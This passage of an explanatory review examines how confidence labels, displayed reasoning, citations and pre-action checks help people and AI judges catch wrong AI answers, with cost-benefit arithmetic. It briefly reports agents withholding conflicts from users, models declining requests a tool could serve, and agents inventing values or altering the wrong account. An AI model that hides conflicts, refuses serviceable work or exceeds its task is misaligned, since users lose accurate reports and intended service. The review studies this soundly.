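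These effects on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Among participants who had seen some sign of confidence, trust then fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by an average of 0.45 if it was right. In ordinary use, people often act before they learn whether an answer was right, so their initial trust may matter more.

Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but in the experiment percentages earned the lowest trust. The experiment used 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, and 30% may look worse than the word "low". The interviewees also disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, a belief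 that would probably lead someone to check less.

The experiment can't show whether source icons lead people to check sources, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the links. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) looked at checking more directly in *Keeping Agents Honest*, using an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" prompt users to verify an answer, and they found positive effects on user experience.

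People who verified answers using the agent's explanations found the process smoother but reported less trust and reliance than those who checked the sources, which Asisof and colleagues describe as a trade-off between smoothness and trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers and showing sources lowered it, but they compared formats, whereas Asisof and colleagues compared ways of verifying. Someone who finds confirmation in a source has a good reason to trust the answer, but higher trust doesn't show that the people who checked sources caught more mistakes.

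The placement of sources can also favour either smooth work or careful checking. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI's help, using one of four source displays. Cards that appeared when the user pointed at a citation let people check a source without interrupting their work. A permanent sidebar showed each source next to the text that cited it. As the number of citations grew, sidebar users scored higher than the others in an automated assessment of critical thinking and combining evidence.

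Every participant had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sidebar would get unwilling readers to check sources. When a purchase can't be cancelled, the agent could still show clause 6 next to its claim about the delivery time, since most users won't open a link to read the clause.

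## Whether displayed reasoning helps people catch wrong answers

People who accept more answers after seeing the reasoning may be judging the answers better, or they may just be easier to convince. To tell which, an experiment has to include both right and wrong answers and count how often people accept each. Acceptance of right answers rises more than acceptance of wrong ones if the reasoning helps people judge, but rises about equally for both if the reasoning only makes answers more persuasive.

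A plausible explanation can persuade AI judges to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that take in both images and text, asking them to accept or reject answers. When a plausible explanation came with the answer, the models' rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for right ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

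### Questions the reader can't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar test on people. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They had studied these subjects, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

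Five groups of 25 people saw answers from DeepSeek's R1. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A second model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Two of its own figures are enough to test this: recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. Since half the answers were wrong,

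*accuracy = ½ × right answers accepted + ½ × (1 − wrong answers accepted)*

and therefore

*wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy*

For the full trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or 55.2%. The last column of the table shows the rates the paper reports directly.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, calculated | Wrong answers accepted, reported |
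| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 2 at most. By the paper's direct count, the second figure didn't rise at all. (The two columns differ slightly because the paper gives slightly different accuracy figures in different places.)

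The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, points the same way. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and 41.9% for those who saw the trace. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces increased false trust. They attribute the high rate in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population.

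The statistic *d′*, used earlier to measure how well agents tell when to halt, can also measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A value of 0 means they can't. The paper's reported acceptance rates give a *d′* of 0.16 with the answer alone. It was higher with every kind of reasoning: 0.39 with the summary, 0.44 with the argument for the answer, 0.54 with arguments for and against, and 0.57 with the full trace.

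These results are uncertain because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. The true effect of traces on acceptance of wrong answers could be about 14 points in either direction. Traces may persuade people of wrong answers, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they do. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the data does look like persuasion. After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they called a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers. Calculating from the paper's other figures, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they called the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones.

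So people judged best when the trace made little sense to them, perhaps because they took their confusion as a warning. Some may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Choosing a format by asking users whether the explanation helped would lead to the wrong choice, because they called the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, and also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it.

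### Arguments for and against an answer

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high among people who saw only the argument for it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw both arguments also accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but that difference is less certain. The safer conclusion is that developers who already show the case for an answer should add the case against it.

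The case against an answer can be weak. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its solution listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result, but the solution contained none of them. The format is more useful when the case against a wrong answer identifies the actual mistake. The buyer of the pump seals would probably change the order after reading "the contract allows 14 days", but would learn little from "the email could be misread".

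People shown arguments for and against an answer were as accurate as those shown the full trace, but they made different errors. They rejected about 7 more of every 100 wrong answers and accepted about 7 fewer of every 100 right ones. These effects cancelled out because half the answers in the experiment were wrong. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, showing the arguments is better than showing the trace only if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about nine times as much as rejecting a right one. For the seals, accepting a wrong answer costs $4,400 and rejecting a right one costs the extra $600 for Supplier B, a ratio of about seven. If the exam results carried over to purchasing, the factory would do slightly better with the trace.

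That leaves out reading time. Each argument could run to 250 words, so reading both could take about two minutes, or $1.39 at $40 an hour. A raw reasoning trace is often longer.

### Finding a planted mistake

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested displayed reasoning on easier material than exam problems beyond the reader's ability. GPT-5 wrote solutions in six formats to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, with about four steps per solution. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked 50 people to identify any step that contained an error. A false alarm means that someone marked a sound solution as wrong or couldn't decide whether it was correct.

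| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms | Errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan followed by its execution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| A general template applied to the problem | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
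| A direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them worse. The evidence for this looks weaker in counts than in percentages. The plan won 26% of the votes and plain text 22%, a difference of two people, and the gap in false alarms is three solutions. Plain text also received the most votes for making errors easy to detect and the highest ratings for being easy to understand.

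The difference in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but it depends on very few planted errors. The researchers planted errors in six arithmetic and logic problems in every format. They also planted errors in three factual problems, but only in the template and smaller-questions formats. The plan's 57.1% therefore comes from six flawed solutions, and one or two awkwardly placed errors could account for much of the shortfall.

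The last column also covers only cases where people had already picked out a step. In every format, people noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of flawed solutions. A buyer who only needs to know whether to reject an order might do equally well with any format, but someone who has to repair the reasoning needs to find the faulty step.

Ordinary users would probably notice fewer errors than the participants, who were students from the lead researcher's own courses and were told in the questions to look for errors. Each participant also saw the same problem solved six times, with errors in only some of the versions, so a wrong number could stand out against the others.

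*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 125 students checked solutions to grade-school word problems. Students who read plain text did much worse than those who saw the steps as an interactive diagram. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85.6%, and located 66.1% of the errors, compared with 85.2%. Both groups took about a minute per solution, and at $40 an hour that time costs around 65 to 70 cents.

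Nine out of ten solutions in this test contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%. The result is about finding errors and provides almost no evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

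The two experiments may still be compatible. A plan or a template gives people more text to read before they reach the calculation. The diagram kept the steps, put the problem beside them, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared, so students could trace a number back to its source. For the seals, placing the email's 10 days next to the contract's 14 would probably help more than an outline of how the agent compared the suppliers.

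### Missing steps and a confident tone

All the errors in these tests appeared on the page, unlike the purchasing agent's error when it leaves out the contract. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared visible errors with omissions. The researchers showed each of 800 people one explanation in which an AI used a picture and a short description of a situation to judge whether something was morally acceptable. They started with sound explanations and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

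People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so a missing step raised the rate by only about 24 points. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. But people who overlooked a flaw of any kind rated their agreement with the AI's verdict at 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost as high as the 4.21 from people who saw a sound explanation.

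Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that six models had written unaided. A second model can look for missing steps, but its results depend heavily on how the request is worded. When a checking model was asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of the missing steps. When it was given a list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. When it was asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

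People's opinion of the verdict affected what they reported. When the verdict matched the answer in the benchmark the situations came from, they reported errors in 4% of sound explanations and 55% of contradictory ones. When it didn't match, they reported errors in 27% and 82%. The gap between sound and contradictory explanations was about the same in both cases, so disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more likely to report an error but no better at telling contradictory explanations from sound ones. A buyer who wants the cheaper supplier may likewise be slow to object to an argument for it.

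Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with words like "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral ones, and 40.5% of those with words like "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less.

That is plausible, but the detection rates for the three kinds of flaw average 58%, which is higher than the average for any tone, so the tone averages appear to include sound explanations too. Part of the drop could therefore come from people wrongly flagging fewer sound explanations. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording hid some real flaws. People's stated trust was almost the same for all three tones, so a survey of users' trust would not have revealed the difference.

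Moral questions are an unusual test, since people can reasonably disagree about the verdict, and a delivery date leaves less room for opinion.

### When reading the reasoning pays

Reading an AI's reasoning is worthwhile only if the reader can check the steps, the error is visible in them, and checking takes less effort than redoing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the last condition with mazes. An AI picked one of four exits and was correct 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

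In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. Further experiments found less overreliance when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money.

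This kind of checking is unusually easy with mazes, because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong route crossed one. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier studies found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. That may be true of Kim and colleagues' factual questions, since a paragraph about Brazil's population is hard to verify without looking up the numbers.

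The three conditions fit into two inequalities. Suppose the agent is wrong with probability *e*, an error costs *L*, reading the reasoning costs *v* and reveals a share *q* of the errors, and redoing the task costs *s* and reveals all of them. Reading is worth the time if

*e q L > v*

and it is a better choice than redoing the task if

*s − v > e (1 − q) L*

The second condition means that the time saved has to be worth more than the errors that reading misses.

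Suppose 5% of the factory's orders contain a hidden mistake that costs $4,400. Reading a 100-word explanation costs 28 cents, and comparing the suppliers' files takes 15 minutes, or $10. Reading pays for itself if it reveals even 0.2% of the mistakes, but it beats comparing the files only if it reveals about 96%. An explanation that leaves out the contract won't come close to that rate. For paper clips, where a mistake costs $15, comparing the files is never worthwhile, and reading is worthwhile only if it reveals more than 37% of the mistakes.

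Having the evidence at hand seems to raise *q*, which is the useful way to improve these odds. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with an AI's help, and some caught its mistakes by comparing its explanation with the evidence. Even so, participants reported using the explanations in 48.1% of cases when the AI was wrong, not much less than the 55.5% when it was right.

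Readers can check an explanation against the evidence only if they have the right evidence. If an agent lists every file on the order and marks the ones its argument relies on, the buyer can at least notice that the contract isn't marked.

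## Weighing costs against reliability, task by task

A requirement is worth imposing when the errors it prevents would have cost more than the requirement does:

*net value per task = (error rate without it − error rate with it) × cost of an error − (computing + reading time + false halts)*

Suppose a requirement cuts errors from 10% of tasks to 6%. The user spends three minutes reading per task, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. One task in 20 ends in a false halt that costs $10 of somebody's time, or $0.50 per task on average. Computing adds a negligible cent or two. The requirement therefore costs about $2.50 per task and prevents errors in 4% of tasks, so it breaks even when an error costs $62.50.

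| Cost of an error | Value of the errors prevented, per task | Net value per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $0.20 | −$2.30 |
| $62.50 | $2.50 | $0 |
| $100 | $4 | $1.50 |
| $10,000 | $400 | $397.50 |

If each error costs $5, errors cost an average of 50 cents per task, so even a requirement that prevented all of them would lose money. The same requirement would gain about $174 per order for the pump seals, where a mistake costs $4,400, and lose $1.90 per order for paper clips, where a mistake costs $15.

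Reading makes up most of the cost, and the user can skip it. Suppose half of the improvement comes from the agent making fewer errors and half from the user catching them. Without reading, the user still gets the agent's half for $0.50, which is worthwhile if an error costs at least $25. Reading adds the other half for $2, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $100. Between those two amounts, it is worth keeping the requirement but not worth reading what the agent writes to meet it.

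The size of the drop in the error rate matters just as much, and developers rarely know how large it is. If the error rate fell only to 9%, the break-even point would be $250.

### Experiments that measure gain and cost together

A single error rate can obscure the difference between two kinds of error, as it can for a system that finds security flaws in software. In *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent flagged suspicious lines in a function, and a second traced where the data on those lines came from and where it went. A third argued for and against a flaw, citing line numbers from the trace for every claim. A fourth, the auditor, checked that the cited lines existed and supported the claims. It could overturn a verdict only by naming a specific mistake in the argument.

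The researchers ran the system with and without the auditor on 435 flawed functions and their 435 repaired versions. The auditor overturned 186 verdicts, nearly all from "flawed" to "safe". In 105 cases it removed a false alarm, and in 81 it dismissed a real flaw. With the auditor, the system flagged 36.8% of the repaired functions, down from 60.9%, but it also found only 50.3% of the flaws, down from 69.0%. The whole system cost 9.3 cents per function.

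On this test, the auditor is worth having only if a missed flaw is less than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which is rarely true in security. But flaws are less common in ordinary code. If one function in 100 had a flaw, the same rates over 10,000 functions would mean about 2,390 fewer false alarms and 19 more missed flaws. The auditor would then be worth having unless a missed flaw were more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. The system may also raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which closely resemble flawed ones.

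Many of the flaws that the auditor wrongly dismissed were missing safety checks. A trace lists only the lines that exist, so the auditor tended to treat a correct inference from a missing line as speculation. A strict rule that every claim needs a citation therefore makes it harder to support findings about what is missing, such as the contract that the purchasing agent left out.

For reasoning, the closest comparison comes from *System 1 agents*, in which Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) gave nine models 1,952 requests involving 157 biomedical tools. The models had to call the right tool with the values stated in the request, or decline if no tool fitted. Each figure below shows the result with reasoning off and then on. (Muse Glimmer has no off setting, so its lowest setting stands in.)

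| Model | Fully correct requests | Calls with an invented value (at least) | Seconds per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.7% → 70.4% | 13.2% → 5.5% | 1.3 → 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 79.8% → 61.4% | 19.7% → 8.5% | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.1% → 83.4% | 16.8% → 17.3% | 1.2 → 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.7% → 83.5% | 13.3% → 11.0% | 1.5 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% → 88.9% | 7.4% → 10.0% | 4.5 → 11.8 |
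| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.9% → 86.6% | 9.6% → 13.0% | 3.7 → 26.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 90.0% → 85.8% | 10.4% → 18.6% | 9.2 → 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.6% → 89.7% | 9.9% → 9.6% | 1.1 → 2.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | 79.4% → 87.9% | 15.5% → 13.0% | 1.9 → 5.5 |

Reasoning helped five models and hurt four, and responses took two to seven times as long. It raised the larger Nemotron's accuracy by 8.5 points and added waiting time worth about 4 cents, so it is worth using if an error costs more than 50 cents. The break-even point is about $9 for Qwen3.8-27B, while for Qwen3.5-27B reasoning added cost without improving accuracy. The smaller Nemotron lost accuracy with reasoning on, largely because of false halts, in which it made no call for a request that a tool could have served. This happened on more than a third of such requests.

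Reasoning helped more when the request left out a value the tool needed. On 174 such requests, the nine models together invented the missing value in 38% of cases without reasoning and 13% with it. All nine models run on a single graphics card, so the figures don't carry over to the largest commercial models.

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models the same clinical questions with an ordinary prompt and with a stricter one. The stricter prompt required them to list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked, judge whether they had enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis if they didn't. A judging model rated 49.3% of the answers to the ordinary prompt as unsafely overconfident, compared with 24.7% of the answers to the stricter one.

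The true improvement is probably smaller. A second judging model measured it at 13.1 points, and physicians agreed with that model in all 46 disputed cases they could assess. On cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7, Grok 4.3 lost 10 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 58. A typical answer also grew by 43 words, which take 11 seconds to read, but this matters far less than Gemini's lost diagnoses.

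Afrasyab also measured the effect of each part of the requirement. Having the models organise their answers under the evidence headings cut overconfidence by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction to hold back cut it by another 14.8. The headings did not keep overconfidence down when the prompt also told the models to commit to an answer; it rose from 46.7% to 79.8%.

Models also disagree about when to withhold an answer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose whether to diagnose a patient, ask for more information or hand the case over to a clinician. Given identical evidence, the models disagreed in 137 of 200 cases.

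AI answers with citations made doctors more accurate on average, but doctors were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI's answer with its sources, and revise if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in 8 of 23 if one did.

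Every physician saw the sources, so the study can't separate the value of the citations from that of the answers. For a strong model, searching for sources added little accuracy. The system found sufficient evidence for only 45.5% of a larger set of questions, and on those questions it raised GPT-5's score from 92.7% to 93.0%. The gain was larger, at 3.4 points, on recent case reports that GPT-5 could not have seen in training.

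### How the requirements affect one another

An agent that has to cite evidence may gather more sources, which gives it more chances to find a contradiction. Two sources make one pair to compare, and six make 15. If each pair independently has a 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, an agent that compares all 15 and stops at any mismatch will stop needlessly on about 26% of tasks.

Agents often fail to make the comparison. In one experiment from *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered questions from stored records and could reply that it didn't know. With only the current record, it answered 28 of 74 questions correctly and replied "unknown" to the other 46. Adding an outdated record didn't make it reply "unknown" more often (it did so 45 times), but correct answers fell to 11, and 16 answers repeated the outdated fact.

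Telling an agent how to resolve conflicts can make it less likely to report them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a stored memory that contradicted their written procedures. The agents halted to ask in 5.9% of 1,383 runs and disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89.0%. When they acted by calling a tool, they almost never wrote anything for the user. One model mentioned the conflict in 31 of the 79 runs where it wrote text, but in only 11 of 53 after the researchers added an instruction for resolving such conflicts.

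In two experiments, people checked source material less often when they were also given explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim and could open two documents about it. Those who saw no explanation opened both documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who saw one. *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) tested coloured marks on suspect passages in AI-written text. Adding explanations to the marks reduced the number of times people viewed the reference text from 12.25 to 9.08 per 20 samples.

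Explanations seem to have replaced some checking without clearly changing how many errors people caught, which may be a saving or a loss. People in the first experiment accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates with and without explanations (32% to 39%), and the second experiment found that explanations did not improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, which would cost nothing, but they did not test this.

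### Five kinds of task

| Task | Most likely to earn its cost | Main gap in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple lookups | A short quotation from the source | Effect of halts |
| Mathematics | Reasoning before the answer | Halts at contradictions |
| Research reports | Citations checked against their sources | How often warnings accompany right answers |
| Coding | Reasoning on hard tasks, with tests | Whether cited lines help developers catch errors |
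| Irreversible actions | A check that can stop the action | Real payments, as opposed to simulations |

Errors in simple lookups usually do little harm and are easy to check for, so long reasoning is rarely worthwhile. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), models did a similarly simple task, sorting citations in scientific papers by purpose. The slowest reasoning model took nearly a thousand times as long per request as the fastest models that answered directly. A quotation adds a few seconds of reading and lets the user confirm the answer on the spot. A link alone is less useful because few people follow it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked links more often than users of the other systems tested, but still only about 12% of the time.

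*Mathematics.* The case for reasoning is strongest here. Qwen4-Max scored 16 points higher on competition problems when it reasoned than when it was forced to give a short answer. If that takes 1,200 extra tokens, or about 16 cents including the cost of waiting, reasoning pays for itself once an error costs $1. Telling a model to reason is worth much less if it already does so without being told. If somebody has to check the result, the solver-and-translator design might supply a readable proof with little loss of accuracy. Citations matter only for results taken from elsewhere.

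A reader can't judge a long research report without its sources, so citations are worth adding, along with a check that they support the claims. In *VeriCite* (2025), removing that check left the correctness of the answers almost unchanged but made the citations much worse. The check is therefore worth running only if somebody will use the citations.

Automatic checks can't yet replace a human reader where a wrong citation would do serious harm. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested detectors on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted false citations. The best detector scored 68.8% on a measure combining the share of false citations it caught and the share of its flags that were correct. The detectors had the most trouble with real cases that the briefs misrepresented.

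Lawyers may still gain from a tool that works from sources. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial described by Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students did two tasks with such a tool, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two without AI. The paper reports that both tools significantly improved the work. vLex, which makes the source-based tool, says in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool also made up less information than o1-preview. The two products differ in too many ways to attribute that difference to citations alone, and o1-preview is now an old model.

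Research agents can also report contradictions they failed to resolve, though this can lower their accuracy. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) added a short instruction telling agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, GPT-5 then expressed uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

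Per 100 questions, that is about 39 fewer wrong answers without a warning and 7 fewer right answers. The trade looks good if someone would base a decision on an error that carried no warning. But the 60.7% covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers also carried a warning that a reader would have to investigate.

*Coding.* Where tests exist, running them is usually cheaper than reading an explanation, and a failed test can trigger a second attempt with more reasoning. Tests miss many security flaws, so cited lines of code are more useful for finding those. The audit in AEGIS suits a team with too many false alarms better than one that must not miss a flaw. When AEGIS followed up ten suspicious lines instead of two, the cost rose from 9 to 36 cents per function, and the system told fewer flawed functions from their repaired versions (93 pairs instead of 122).

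*Irreversible actions.* A payment has to be checked before it goes through, because a later explanation can't prevent it. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested this kind of check on simulated airline customers. Whenever the agent was about to change a record, a second model read the conversation and the company's rules, then either allowed the action or blocked it and named what was missing. The share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

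The gain per attempt was smaller, at 7 points for GPT-5.4, 3 for Sonnet and about zero for Gemini, whose errors became more predictable but not less frequent. The check added 13 to 45 seconds per task and raised the computing cost of GPT-5.4's run by 21%. Even if the check takes 45 seconds and that wait costs 50 cents, it is worth running with GPT-5.4 when a failed task costs more than about $7, and with Sonnet when one costs more than about $17. Sizeable payments easily exceed both amounts.

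Blocking too many actions can cancel the benefit of checking them. Kang and colleagues also tried a program that checked the details of each action without reading the conversation. On tasks where the agent should have acted, the program cut the share that Sonnet completed in all four attempts from 50% to 19%.

### Ways to lower the price

The largest saving comes from matching the requirement to the cost of an error. Suppose an error would cost $1,000 on 10 of 100 tasks and $5 on the rest. Applying the $2.50 requirement from the first example to all 100 gains $418 and costs $250, a net gain of $168. Applying it only to the ten high-cost tasks gains $400 and costs $25, a net gain of $375. Even if the sorting missed two of those ten, the net gain would be $300.

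Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested this kind of sorting with simulated shop customers. Routine requests took the ordinary path. Requests in which the customer's wishes, the firm's records and its rules conflicted took a stricter path, where the agent could clarify the request and any change to a record was checked first. Success on the requests with conflicts improved in all three configurations. Results across all requests were mixed, but the sorting avoided the extra steps for most requests that didn't need them.

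Some checks affect running time and cost so little that a developer can run them on every action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turned company rules into a program that approves or blocks each tool call. The program changed the average running time by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Tzanis and Klontzas went further and stopped their agents from writing values. Instead, a model chose each value from a list that a program drew up from the request and the tool's documentation. The program asked the user for any required value that was missing. Their best agent got 93.9% of requests fully correct, and a faster one got 92.9% in 2.6 seconds. The best ordinary model got 91.3% and took 4.5 seconds. None of the constrained agents invented a value, but they could still pick the wrong one. For example, a purchasing agent built this way could choose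 the email's 10 days over the contract's 14.

Hiding reasons and sources until a user opens them saves reading time without deleting anything. If one user in eight opens a 100-word explanation, its average reading cost per user falls from 28 cents to under 4 cents. The benefit also falls, unless the users who open it are the ones who need it.

Folding sources seems to do little harm. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 people used one of five displays. A list they had to expand drew the most clicks on sources, 0.85 on average, and cards that appeared when the user pointed at a citation drew the fewest, 0.32. The cards may have contained enough information to make a click unnecessary. He and Liu found that people who opened a folded panel did more sustained reading than people who used the other displays. Neither result shows that folding helps people catch errors, and comparable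 measurements for folded reasoning are lacking.

Limiting citations to the claims that matter is harder to assess, because no experiment has compared it directly with citing everything. Checking ten citations at 30 seconds each costs $3.33, while checking only the two that decide the question costs 67 cents. But an agent choosing those two could overlook the delivery terms and cite the prices instead. A developer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by listing in advance the claims that need citations, such as the price, the delivery date and the document that governs each. Interviewees in the study by Warren and colleagues suggested showing a short excerpt from the source, which would make each check cheaper.

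Stopping an agent only before irreversible steps removes most interruptions, because agents usually read far more than they change. In PolicyGuard, lookups skipped the check and added no overhead.

This approach is limited because the check depends on what the agent has already looked up. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), two customers matched the same search, but the lookup tool returned only one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol sometimes changed the wrong customer's account. More reasoning could do little to help because nothing the agent had seen revealed the second customer. Making the lookup return every match eliminated these errors.
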